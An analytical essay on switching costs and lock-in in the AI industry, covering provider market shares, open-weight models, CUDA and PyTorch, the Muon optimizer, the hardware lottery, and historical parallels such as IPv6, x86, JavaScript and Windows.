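Among about 120,000 businesses on OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of combined spending on Anthropic and OpenAI fell from three-quarters early in 2026 to about half in September, according to 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal story. If these businesses had been spending $75 on Anthropic for every $25 on OpenAI, OpenAI could have drawn level by tripling its sales to them, even if Anthropic's sales did not fall.

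*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude's user base grew around OpenAI's major model launches and ChatGPT's grew around Anthropic's, with little sign that either was taking users from the other. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in a market growing this fast, a company can gain users overall in the same month that it loses many to a rival.

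Businesses can also switch to open-weight models, usually at a much lower price. Demirer and colleagues found that these models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third in late 2025. Among businesses more generally, Menlo Ventures estimates that open models' share of usage rose from 11 to 19 per cent over the following year, although they still received only 4 per cent of spending. Those shares of usage and spending are consistent if open models cost about 80 per cent less per token.

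Most businesses that use open-weight models seem to be adding a supplier while still paying Anthropic or OpenAI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses payments to services that host many models as a rough measure of open-weight use. The share of AI-buying businesses that used such services rose from 4.5 per cent in January 2026 to 6.1 per cent in July. In June, 93.2 per cent of the businesses using them also paid Anthropic and 85.8 per cent also paid OpenAI. Ramp concludes that open models do not appear to be replacing the two companies. But these figures would not reveal whether a business had moved most of its work to an open model and kept only a small Anthropic subscription.

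Some companies have switched providers. The State of AI reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026, and that its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months. Another startup, Reevo, has been moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, partly to save money and partly to depend less on one company, though its chief executive said he might change his mind again. Both companies sell AI products, so they have large bills to cut and engineers who can manage a move. An insurer with a few thousand chatbot subscriptions has smaller bills and fewer such engineers.

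To measure switching properly, researchers would need to follow the same businesses over time and record how much of each one's existing work moved between providers. None of these published figures come from a study like that.

### Whether switching costs are rising

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) make the clearest claim that switching is becoming harder, in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of executives at 100 very large companies that the investment firm a16z published in January 2026. They say that "switching costs are rising", which helps whichever provider a company adopted first. As evidence, they cite the many OpenAI customers who still used older models because these "work well enough". Only 46 per cent of OpenAI's customers used its newest models, whereas 75 per cent of Anthropic's used one of that company's most advanced.

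This evidence is thin, because the survey gives no figure for the cost of switching, and customers who are satisfied with an old model may not want to leave it. In the same survey, 81 per cent of companies were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. Ramp calls the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming tools "minimal".

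Each investor published a ranking that favours a company it has invested in, which is a further reason for caution. a16z, which discloses its investment in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56 per cent. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of API spending in 2025 at 40 per cent and OpenAI's at 27 per cent. Both could be right, because the two firms surveyed different kinds of business and measured different things.

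The spread of agents is a reason to expect higher switching costs. Menlo Ventures reports that agents now account for 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter. A company that runs many agents needs software to control when each one runs, which files and tools it may use, and what happens if a step fails. If the company builds this software on one provider's platform, it has to rebuild it to leave.

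Marshall reports an August 2026 VentureBeat survey of businesses about these platforms. Of the 75 that used OpenAI's, 52 (69 per cent) called it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 (38 per cent) that used Anthropic's. If that difference is real, a business that uses OpenAI's platform has typically built more on it and would have more to redo if it switched. However, respondents chose whether to take part, and most came from medium-sized companies outside the technology industry. Between the spring and August, the leading platform also changed from Microsoft's to Anthropic's, back to Microsoft's and then to OpenAI's. Businesses can hardly have rebuilt their systems that often, so most of that apparent turnover must come from changes in the sample.

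Customers may also be more locked in to companies that sell more than AI. According to Ramp (2026), Google and Microsoft have an indirect hold on their customers that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. Consistent with this, 65 per cent of companies in the a16z survey preferred to buy AI from an existing supplier where they could. They said this made the AI easier to connect to their other systems and simpler to buy.

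In VentureBeat's survey, 28 per cent of businesses said their main worry about letting a model provider coordinate their agents was inflexibility across models and tools, and another 16 per cent said it was lock-in to the vendor. A third of the businesses surveyed expected to combine a provider's own tools with outside software by the end of 2026, while 26 per cent expected to rely on a service that the provider manages. Keeping some of the coordination in outside software takes more work now but leaves less to rebuild if the business changes provider later.

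## Which parts of AI development stay fixed while models change

A business that keeps its coordination software separate can replace its model more easily, but it still relies on that software and on the format in which it sends requests. Much of the technology beneath AI products has changed far more slowly than the models. It forms layers, such as chips, programming tools and training methods. (These are different from the layers inside a neural network.)

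The dates below are approximate, because most of these choices took several years to become dominant. Few of the challengers have a published market share.

| Layer | Leading choice | Leading since about | Main challenger | Challenger's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | Nvidia's graphics chips | 2012 | Custom chips, such as Google's TPUs | Forecast at 28% of AI server shipments in 2026 |
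| Chip software | Nvidia's CUDA | 2012 | Google's, Amazon's and AMD's software | Runs very large jobs, but has fewer outside developers |
| Framework | PyTorch | 2019 | Google's JAX | Used for Google's Gemini models |
| Training rule | Gradient descent | 1980s | Evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights | Mostly research |
| Optimizer | Adam | 2016 | Muon | Used for several large open-weight models |
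| Tokenization | Pieces of words | 2016 | Models that read raw bytes | Mostly research |
| Pretraining task | Predicting the next token | 2020 | Text diffusion | On sale, but behind the most capable models |
| Use of earlier text | Attention | 2018 | Linear attention | In five of eleven leading open-weight models, always alongside layers that retrieve earlier tokens |
| Request format | OpenAI's chat format | 2023 | Anthropic's format and a newer one from OpenAI | Both in wide use |
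| Tool protocol | Model Context Protocol | 2025 | Direct use of command-line programs | Common among programming agents |

A framework is a library of ready-made operations for building and training networks. The optimizer sets how far each weight moves at each step of gradient descent. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Anthropic published it in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months.

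A layer that looks fixed today may have changed recently. Google's TensorFlow was the leading framework before PyTorch, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter. An estimated 85 per cent of AI applications now use PyTorch, according to *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026).

### Why some layers change faster than others

The more people have built on a layer, the more slowly it tends to change. When PyTorch overtook TensorFlow, far fewer AI products existed than today. A company that left PyTorch now would have to replace or adapt the training, serving and debugging tools that others have written for it.

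A part is also more likely to stay fixed if many people have to change it together. A laboratory can use a new optimizer for its next model without telling anyone, and the finished model will work with the same chips and applications. A new tool protocol is useful only if toolmakers support it, although an application can support both the old and new protocols during the switch.

A substitute is easier to adopt if other programs can use it the same way they used the original. Many model providers, for example, accept requests in OpenAI's format. Imitating an Nvidia chip is harder because the fastest CUDA programs depend on hardware details, such as how much memory sits beside each group of processors.

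Models are easy to replace on all three counts, which explains much of their turnover. Tokenization is harder to change. A developer can choose new tokens for a new model, but an existing model has learned a list of numbers for each of its tokens, so changing the tokens requires more training.

### How a stable interface helps models change

Businesses can swap models on OpenRouter because the request format stays the same. Each business that writes software for that format gives the next provider a reason to support it, so frequent changes of model can coexist with lock-in to the format and may even strengthen it.

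A request format can limit what information passes through it, even though software can easily translate one format into another. OpenAI's older chat format, for example, does not carry a model's private reasoning over from one request to the next, and OpenAI introduced its newer format in 2025 partly to fix this.

PyTorch may be becoming more entrenched in the same way. Chip makers competing with Nvidia now write software that lets PyTorch programs run on their chips. As PyTorch supports more chips, developers have less reason to use another framework.

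### The hardware lottery

The parts of AI development that change slowly can influence which methods succeed in the faster-changing parts. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better.

Hooker's main example is neural networks, which rely on multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s were bad at this because they worked through instructions one at a time and had to keep fetching data from memory. Graphics chips, designed for video games, could do many simple multiplications at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. By her account, another team did the same a year later with two processor cores and four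 graphics chips.

Chip makers then began designing for the winner. Hooker reports that a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and makes money only if people use it for more than three years. Designers therefore favour operations that are already popular, and matrix multiplication was a safe choice. Google designed its first TPU alongside TensorFlow. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, says the TPU did 30 to 80 times as much neural-network arithmetic per watt as other hardware.

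The transformer suited such chips even better than recurrent networks did, because it can process a whole training text at once. In 2022 Nvidia gave its H100 chip features designed to speed up transformers. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Google will launch two more TPUs in 2027. If they took two or three years to develop, their designers started in 2024 or 2025, around the time reasoning training appeared.

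Ideas that need other operations become relatively more expensive to try. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts form a whole. They ran reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on graphics chips and TPUs.

This effect can be large. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a Huawei chip, described earlier, a linear-attention layer performed its multiplications about 26 times more slowly than a full-attention layer. New code recovered some of the lost speed, which suggests that software caused part of the slowdown.

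Researchers can also adapt competing architectures to existing chips. In 2024 Mamba's designers reorganised its recurrent layer around matrix multiplication, making it two to eight times as fast. Researchers can influence chip makers too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which would help create a market for those chips.

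### Whether transformers won on merit

*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues that transformers became dominant because they were the easiest choice on graphics chips, and that the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. The paper relies heavily on an analogy with the brain, whose regions differ in structure. This analogy can't show that a more varied design would have outperformed a transformer trained on the same budget.

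There is good evidence that transformers also won on merit. Gundlach and colleagues compared architectures by the amount of arithmetic they needed, not training time, so chip speed can't explain the transformer's lead over the LSTM. Like transformers, LSTMs consist largely of matrix multiplications, and Google was running them on its first TPU before the transformer existed.

Chips could still have indirectly affected the competition between transformers and recurrent networks, because engineers had more reason to improve the architecture that trained faster. The later success of redesigned recurrent networks fits this explanation. The hardware lottery probably widened a lead that transformers would have had over the LSTMs of 2017 anyway. It is much harder to say how transformers would compare with a design that has never had suitable chips. Hooker accepts that evidence on such questions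 is scarce, since nobody can rerun history with different hardware.

### What leaving CUDA involves

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for general computation. Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They write in PyTorch, which passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that carries it out on the chip. Moving a large model to another company's chips can involve several kinds of work:

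- Kernels. Engineers have to rewrite any that they wrote specially for Nvidia's chips.
- Communication. A large model runs on many chips at once, and each maker has its own software for passing numbers between them.
- Layout. The best way to divide a model among chips, and the best sizes for its tables of weights, vary from one chip to another.
- Testing. Engineers need new tools to find slow steps, and they have to check that small differences in rounding do not spoil the results.

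SemiAnalysis argues that CUDA's advantage comes more from millions of outside developers than from Nvidia's own engineers. This is a network effect, because the kernels that outside developers publish and the bugs they report help later users.

The cost of switching to another chip matters least to the biggest customers. Suppose switching costs $5 million in engineers' time and cuts the computing bill by 30 per cent. A company that spends $1 million a year on computing would need almost 17 years to recover the cost, while one that spends $1 billion would need about six days. Even if the larger company had ten times as much software to move, it would recover the cost in two months.

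### Rival chips in late 2026

Google has the most complete alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs. Google also sells TPUs to other companies. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic wanted at least a million of them and that Meta is another big customer.

Smaller developers found TPUs awkward to use because most of them wrote their code in PyTorch. In 2020 Google released software to connect PyTorch to TPUs, but programmers had to mark which parts of their code to compile, and compiling was slow. They also couldn't run operations one at a time, as researchers often do when testing an idea.

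Google and Meta released a replacement, TorchTPU, in October 2026. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) explains that a programmer can now move a model to a TPU by changing the word "cuda" to "tpu". TorchTPU supports about 450 basic operations, and its developers checked that it could run the 5,000 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Some of Google's largest cloud customers already use it. However, a model designed around graphics chips will not reach a TPU's full speed without further changes.

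Amazon released similar software for its Trainium chips in the same week, and it is still a public test version. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) describes another one-word change. AI agents helped Amazon check the software, according to *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (Amazon Science, 2026).

PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026) notes that TorchNeuron has to recompile a program for each new input size, so its makers recommend padding inputs to a fixed size. This could be expensive, because if the fixed size is 1,024 tokens, a 700-token text needs 324 blank tokens and the chip processes 46 per cent more tokens than the text contains.

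AMD's graphics chips are the most similar to Nvidia's, but its software has held them back. SemiAnalysis found that until late 2024 PyTorch's automated tests did not cover the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write that they once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. They now report better software, though AMD's own development systems are still unstable. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026) describes the two companies' plan to build large-scale computing infrastructure that does not depend on Nvidia's CUDA software.

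Portable compilers could make it easier to move between different makers' chips. Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets a programmer write a kernel once and compile it for several of them. In early 2023 SemiAnalysis predicted that such tools would end CUDA's position as the default software for machine learning. Most developers now write in PyTorch, but Nvidia still dominates the market for the chips that run it. A portable kernel can produce correct results on every chip and still be slow on some, so engineers continue to write chip-specific versions for the most demanding steps.

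Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's market share at about 70 per cent, while 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts it at about 90 per cent. The estimates may differ because only the lower one counts the chips that companies make for themselves.

Custom chips are gaining share, but slowly compared with the pace at which AI models change. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that they will account for 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026, with their shipments growing 44.6 per cent and those of graphics chips sold on the open market growing 16.1 per cent. If both rates continued, custom chips would pass half of shipments in 2031.

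### Muon's challenge to Adam

Optimizers have started to change after about a decade of stability. At each step of training, gradient descent calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how the model's error would change if that weight changed. Adam, which dates from 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight:

step = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

The Adam optimizer moves a weight whose gradient is always 0.01 as far as one whose gradient is always 10. It needs little tuning and works on many kinds of network, which helps explain why developers kept it.

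Muon, which Keller Jordan and others published in late 2024, updates a whole table of weights together. A step along the gradient often changes the network's response to some inputs much more than to others, and Muon evens out these changes. The example below uses a two-by-two table, assumes that the gradient stays the same from step to step, and leaves out the learning rate and the direction of the step.

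| Update | First row | Second row | Effect on input (1, 1) | Effect on input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4.25, 3.75 | 3.75, 4.25 | (8, 8) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Adam | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The plain gradient changes the response to the first input 16 times as much as the response to the second. Adam changes only the first response, and Muon changes both equally.

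In 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW, the usual version of Adam. Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, and Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5. Researchers at Stanford then tuned the competing optimizers more carefully and found smaller gains for methods like Muon, about 1.4× for models with 100 million weights and only 1.1× for models with 1.2 billion. The size of the gain for the biggest models is unclear.

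Even a 1.1× efficiency gain can justify a change, because it would save about $4.5 million on a $50 million training run. The Dvorak keyboard also offered a small gain, but typists had to retrain to get it. By contrast, an AI developer can test the Muon optimizer on a small model first, PyTorch now includes it, and users of the finished model don't have to change anything.

Switching from Adam to Muon also changes fairly little. Muon is still a form of gradient descent, and developers usually keep Adam for some of the weights, including those that represent tokens. Moonshot found little benefit in using Muon to fine-tune models pretrained with AdamW. Muon's extra calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so it suits the chips that companies already own.

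### Infrastructure that outlasts a model

A company can profit from the slower-changing layers even if it loses the lead in models. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply the economist David Teece's older argument that an innovator's profits depend on whether rivals can copy its knowledge and on who controls the complementary assets, the other things needed to turn an innovation into a product.

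Azoulay and colleagues list six such assets for AI: computing equipment and its software, the capacity to serve models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and user feedback that improves the model. An asset can keep newcomers out if it is specialised and has few substitutes, but it gives its owner little power if anyone can buy it. Azoulay and colleagues expected a few large companies to control the main models and newcomers mostly to build applications on top of them.

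Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI tracks only the largest chip designers.

But owning computing power has not guaranteed the best model. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100 chips, worth about $10 billion, by the end of 2024, but it doesn't have the leading model. Anthropic, a newcomer in 2021, competes for the lead while relying on chips from Google and Amazon. Google therefore earns money from some customers who choose Claude over its own Gemini.

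Azoulay and colleagues accept that new techniques can make an asset less valuable. After the weights of Meta's Llama leaked in March 2023, outside developers quickly built on them. By the end of that year, 30 per cent of the language models that startups and academic groups introduced were derived from Llama. The groups that used Llama avoided the cost of pretraining only because Meta had already paid it.

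### Telling merit from the cost of leaving

A layer may last because it is still the best choice or because switching away from it is too difficult or expensive. Market shares look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

Some of the most useful evidence on lock-in comes from developers who have already done the work of switching away from a standard design. MiniMax replaced most of its full attention with linear attention and later went back. It had already shown it could build a model with mostly linear attention, so its return suggests that full attention worked better for its purposes, at least with the software of the time.

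Google can train its models on its own chips, TPUs, without CUDA, yet it developed the transformer and still uses gradient descent. CUDA therefore can't be the only thing keeping those methods in place. But TPUs also favour matrix multiplication, so Google's choices don't rule out a wider hardware lottery, in which methods succeed because they suit the available hardware.

TorchTPU and TorchNeuron make it easier to move from CUDA to TPUs or Trainium, which will test whether the difficulty of switching has kept developers with Nvidia. If many small developers now move, it probably had. If few do, Nvidia's chips may suit them better, although a shortage of rival chips would have the same result. New companies' choices are harder to interpret, because a company with no CUDA code of its own still benefits from the CUDA code others have written.

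虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia's best AI chips cost about $30,000 each and that the company's profit margin is 75 per cent, about 20 points above its closest competitor's. Customers might pay this much for a better chip or to avoid rewriting their software, so the prices alone don't show whether they are locked in.

Current evidence suggests that attention has lasted mainly because it works well, and that CUDA has lasted in good part because switching away from it is hard, especially for small developers. Tokenization and next-token pretraining are harder to judge because the alternatives to them have been tested much less at large scale.

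A design's merit can come from past investment in it. Azoulay and colleagues discuss the possibility that the transformer is a dominant design, one that helps a field progress for years and later holds it back. Engineers have spent years improving transformers and the chips that run them. A fair test of a new design would therefore need chips made for it, and by Hooker's figures, developing one such chip would cost at least $30 million.

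## How TCP/IP, x86, JavaScript and Windows lasted in fast-moving industries

CUDA and PyTorch have not led long enough to show whether they will last for decades, but some older computing technologies have. The internet's communication rules (TCP/IP), the x86 instructions that most PC processors follow, the JavaScript programming language and Microsoft's Windows all date from 1995 or earlier. The machines and companies around them have changed many times since, but billions of people still rely on them.

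### TCP/IP

TCP/IP is a set of protocols, or shared rules, for splitting data into packets and delivering them across different networks. The US Defense Department's research agency funded it, and on 1 January 1983 required everyone on the agency's network to adopt it or lose their connection. Since then, fibre and mobile data have largely replaced telephone modems, and people have built the web and online video on top of TCP/IP.

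Many governments and computer companies expected a set of standards called OSI to replace TCP/IP. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts that the US government ordered its agencies to buy computers that used OSI for purchases after August 1990. But anyone with an interest could join the OSI committees, so rival computer and telephone companies argued for years and sometimes settled a dispute by including both designs. TCP/IP was free and already worked. In *Fwd*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, Chiappa (2013) adds that a major reason OSI failed was that TCP/IP already had more users, and people on a bigger network can reach more people.

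Engineers have also tried to replace one part of TCP/IP, its address system. Addresses in IPv4, the version in use since 1983, have 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. By 1990 it was clear that these would run out. In 1994 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, settled on IPv6, whose addresses have 128 digits. The IETF's *Concluded WG IPNG (ipngwg)* lists the first specification in December 1995. A revision by Deering and Hinden (1998), *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification*, was still only a Draft Standard. IPv6 became a full Internet Standard in July 2017 (Deering and Hinden, 2017).

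Adoption has taken even longer. On 28 March 2026, the share of Google's users reaching it over IPv6 passed half for the first time, at 50.1 per cent (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). The share was 73 per cent in France and 10 per cent in Spain. APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, weights each country by its number of internet users and gives a worldwide figure of 42 per cent for April (*Google hits 50% IPv6*, 2026). Both figures count people, but IPv6 carries only about 10 per cent of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks connect to one another (Bush, 2026, *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*).

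The main obstacle to replacing IPv4 is that a computer with only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv6. Huston (2025) explains in *How We Measure* that every network therefore has to keep running IPv4 alongside IPv6 until everyone else has IPv6. A company that adds IPv6 early pays for a second system and gets little in return, because IPv6 is no faster or more secure.

Network address translation (NAT) eased the shortage of IPv4 addresses by letting many devices share one. Suppose a household has seven devices and one public address. When a laptop requests a web page, the router sends the request from the public address with a label, such as port 40001, and records that this port belongs to the laptop. When the reply arrives for that port, the router passes it to the laptop. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) estimates that about 20 billion devices were sharing 3 billion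 IPv4 addresses, or roughly seven to an address. A network could install NAT without waiting for anyone else, whereas IPv6 was of little use until other networks and websites had it too.

APNIC extrapolates that everyone will have IPv6 in late 2045 if adoption continues in a straight line, but use in the United States had been flat since 2019. APNIC argued in a 2026 article that the slow pace is not a failure. Companies with IPv4 networks were getting their money's worth from them, while newcomers such as India's Reliance Jio often built on IPv6 from the start. We would expect this pattern if the installed base were the main reason IPv4 has lasted.

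AI may now be adding some pressure to adopt IPv6. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* that large AI clusters can use up their private IPv4 addresses before they run short of computing capacity or electricity. In November Google began letting customers run some clusters on IPv6 alone, though these still need converters to reach IPv4-only systems.

### x86

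A processor's instruction set is the list of operations it can carry out, each with its own binary code. Most finished programs consist of these codes, so a program made for one instruction set won't run on another without translation. Intel introduced x86 with its 8086 processor in 1978, and IBM chose a variant of that chip for its first PC in 1981. Engineers have since redesigned the chips completely. From the mid-1990s, x86 processors translated each instruction into simpler internal ones, so Intel could change a chip's internal design without breaking existing programs.

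By then the 32-bit version of x86 was becoming too limited, because a program could address only about 4 gigabytes of memory. Intel and Hewlett-Packard designed a 64-bit replacement, Itanium, with a new instruction set. It relied on compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions, to work out in advance which operations could run at the same time. The first Itanium went on sale in 2001. It ran old x86 programs slowly, and compilers often failed to find enough simultaneous operations to use the chip fully.

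Intel created a new instruction set for its 64-bit Itanium chips, while its smaller competitor AMD added 64-bit instructions to x86. AMD's chips, released in 2003, ran existing 32-bit programs at full speed, so buyers could use them immediately and update programs one at a time. Suppose an office needs 20 programs, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being available for a new instruction set. The chance of getting all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Buyers of AMD's chips didn't have to take that risk. Intel adopted AMD's extension in 2004 and shipped its last Itaniums in 2021. Itanium is an imperfect test of lock-in because its speed was disappointing, and a better chip might have persuaded more people to convert their software.

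Arm, a rival instruction set, grew in phones, where low power consumption was essential and users had no x86 programs to give up. It then moved into computers. When Apple began putting its own Arm chips in Macs in 2020, it included Rosetta 2, which translates most of an x86 program before the program first runs. The new chips were fast enough that many translated programs ran at least as well as they had on Intel Macs. Apple finished the change in 2023. It could move all its customers because it controls the Mac's hardware and operating system, and it had already changed instruction sets twice. No single company has that control over Windows PCs, most of which still use x86. Cloud companies have also adopted Arm quickly, partly because they can recompile much of their own software.

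### JavaScript

Brendan Eich joined Netscape in April 1995, expecting to put an existing language, Scheme, into its browser. Netscape was then negotiating with Sun Microsystems to use Sun's new language, Java, and managers at both companies wanted a simpler language to go with it. According to Wirfs-Brock and Eich (2020), Eich created the first version of JavaScript in ten days that May.

When Netscape introduced JavaScript, its browser had just displaced Mosaic, the program that made the web popular. By 2000 Netscape was itself in rapid decline. JavaScript survived because Microsoft had copied it for its own browser and web developers had used it everywhere, including on a huge number of pages that nobody maintained. New browsers had to run those pages as they were. Even small mistakes have lasted. JavaScript wrongly reports the type of "null" as "object", and correcting this would break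 existing sites.

The committee responsible for JavaScript spent nearly ten years on an ambitious fourth edition and then abandoned it. Its modest revision in 2009 and major one in 2015 were more successful, and both were designed to keep old pages working. The official specification grew from 95 pages in 1997 to 545 in 2015.

Google tried to offer an alternative to JavaScript with Dart, a language for large web applications that could run directly or be compiled to JavaScript (Chromium Blog, 2011). Dart's developers (2012) released an experimental browser that ran it directly, but CIO's *Google refocuses Dart as a JavaScript helper* reports that no other browser maker made a serious move to adopt it. Dart's developers (2015) gave up the plan to build it into Chrome and concentrated on compiling it to JavaScript, which their users were already doing. The compiler was a good converter for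 programmers who disliked JavaScript, but it also gave other browser makers less reason to support any other language.

WebAssembly, a compact format that browsers can run quickly, was better received, and all the main browsers supported it by the end of 2017. At first it was a poor substitute for JavaScript because, as the Dart developer Nystrom noted in *WebAssembly and Dart* (2015), it had no automatic memory management and couldn't reach the contents of a page. Browsers have since added automatic memory management, and Dart programs can now use WebAssembly, but they usually still go through JavaScript to change the page.

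### Windows

Microsoft released Windows in 1985, and it became the standard operating system for PCs in the early 1990s. Programs written for Windows rely on its built-in functions to open files, draw menus and print, so they must be converted or translated to run on any other system.

Microsoft took great care to keep old programs working. The game SimCity, for instance, read memory it had already given back to the system, a bug that was harmless on older versions of Windows. Microsoft added code to Windows 95 that recognised SimCity and waited before reusing that memory. In 2001 Microsoft moved home users to a version of Windows with a different core, originally written for business machines, and most of their programs still ran.

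OS/2, IBM's failed attempt to replace Windows, could run Windows programs starting in 1992. This made OS/2 easier to try, but it also let software companies write for Windows alone and reach both groups of customers. In 2012 Microsoft released Windows RT, a version for Arm tablets that looked like ordinary Windows but couldn't run existing desktop programs. The next year it wrote off $900 million on the tablets. The tablets also had few new apps and a high price, but their failure suggests that customers were more attached to their existing programs than to Microsoft.

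Windows still runs on around 70 per cent of desktop and laptop computers, judging by web traffic. But phones created a much larger market in which Windows programs were of little use, and Microsoft failed there. Android overtook Windows in 2017 as the most used operating system for web browsing. Many tasks that once needed a Windows program also moved into the browser, which made people less dependent on Windows and more dependent on JavaScript.

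### The hourglass model

The internet has many kinds of physical connection at the bottom, one dominant protocol, IP, in the middle, and many applications at the top. Engineers compare this arrangement to an hourglass. *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture* (Akhshabi and Dovrolis, 2011) uses a simulation to test whether competition alone could produce it.

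The simulation starts with ten layers of ten protocols. Each round has four steps:

1. New protocols appear in random layers, at about 5 per cent of the existing total.
2. Each new protocol forms random links with the layers above and below. A protocol in the bottom layer has a 90 per cent chance of serving any given protocol above it. This chance falls steadily to 10 per cent in the ninth layer.
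3. Each protocol receives a value. Those at the top are worth 1, and every other protocol is worth the combined value of the protocols that use it.
4. A protocol may die if another in its layer serves at least 60 per cent of the same users and has a higher value.

The probability of death in each round is

e^(−z × r / (1 − r))

Here r is the protocol's value divided by that of its strongest competitor, and z is normally 1. If the protocol has a value of 5 and the competitor has a value of 10, r is 0.5 and the protocol has a 37 per cent chance of dying. Against the same competitor, the chance is 78 per cent for a protocol with a value of 2 and about 0.01 per cent for one with a value of 9.

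Over 1,000 runs, the layers almost always formed an hourglass, usually with the sixth layer as the narrowest. Protocols near the top have few users in common, so they rarely compete. Those near the bottom share nearly all their users, so their values are similar and few are eliminated. In the middle, where each link has about an even chance of forming, a protocol that happens to gain many users can eliminate most of the others.

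The longest-lived protocol in the sixth layer almost always lasted at least 50 rounds of a 100-round run, while 90 per cent of the others in that layer lasted fewer than 20. Akhshabi and Dovrolis then multiplied each protocol's value by a random quality between 0.8 and 1. In about 30 per cent of runs, the longest-lived protocol in the middle had a quality below 0.9. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if quality had made no difference, so better protocols had an advantage but often lost. In a Georgia Tech announcement, Dovrolis said the winners were often lower-quality protocols "created early and with just the right set of connections".

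In the simulation, rapid innovation in the layer above a dominant protocol could break its lock-in. The protocol became vulnerable when many new protocols appeared in that layer and too few of them used it. But when Akhshabi and Dovrolis assumed that fierce competition in a layer discourages people from creating new protocols for it, replacing the dominant protocol became practically impossible. They think IPv4 is especially safe because the layer directly above it has also barely changed. New applications arrive constantly, but they use the same few protocols between them and IPv4.

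Their paper had a mixed reception. Boston University's *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011) calls it the most discussed at that year's conference and reports complaints that the model doesn't resemble reality. One reviewer objected that the researchers knew the answer they wanted and could adjust the model until it appeared, and the researchers did choose the settings for TCP/IP by trial and error. Another thought the internet has one protocol in the middle simply because it needs one system of addresses. The model's explanation of IPv6's troubles is close to circular, because "quality" can include how widely people have already deployed a protocol. The model also leaves out converters, which mattered a great deal in the histories of x86 and JavaScript. It shows that a few simple rules can produce an hourglass, but it is weak evidence that those rules produced the internet's.

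### Dominant technologies that fell

TCP/IP, x86, JavaScript and Windows are famous partly because they survived, so their histories don't show how often dominant technologies last. If 100 computing technologies were dominant in 1995, a writer could pick these same four survivors whether five or 60 of the 100 were still dominant today.

It is just as easy to find technologies that fell:

- Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser, had more than 90 per cent of the market in the early 2000s. Google's Chrome overtook it in 2012, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. People could install a second browser in minutes and keep the first, and most pages worked in both. Some companies had internal pages that worked only in Internet Explorer, and Microsoft still supports these through a special mode in its newer browser.
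- Flash played most of the video and games on the web in the late 2000s. Apple never allowed it on the iPhone, so sites that wanted iPhone users rebuilt their pages with JavaScript and other open standards. Flash's owner, Adobe, ended support in 2020.
- Symbian, the system on most of Nokia's smartphones, ran nearly half of the smartphones sold in 2009 and only about a tenth by the end of 2011. People replaced their phones every few years, and most had few Symbian apps to give up.

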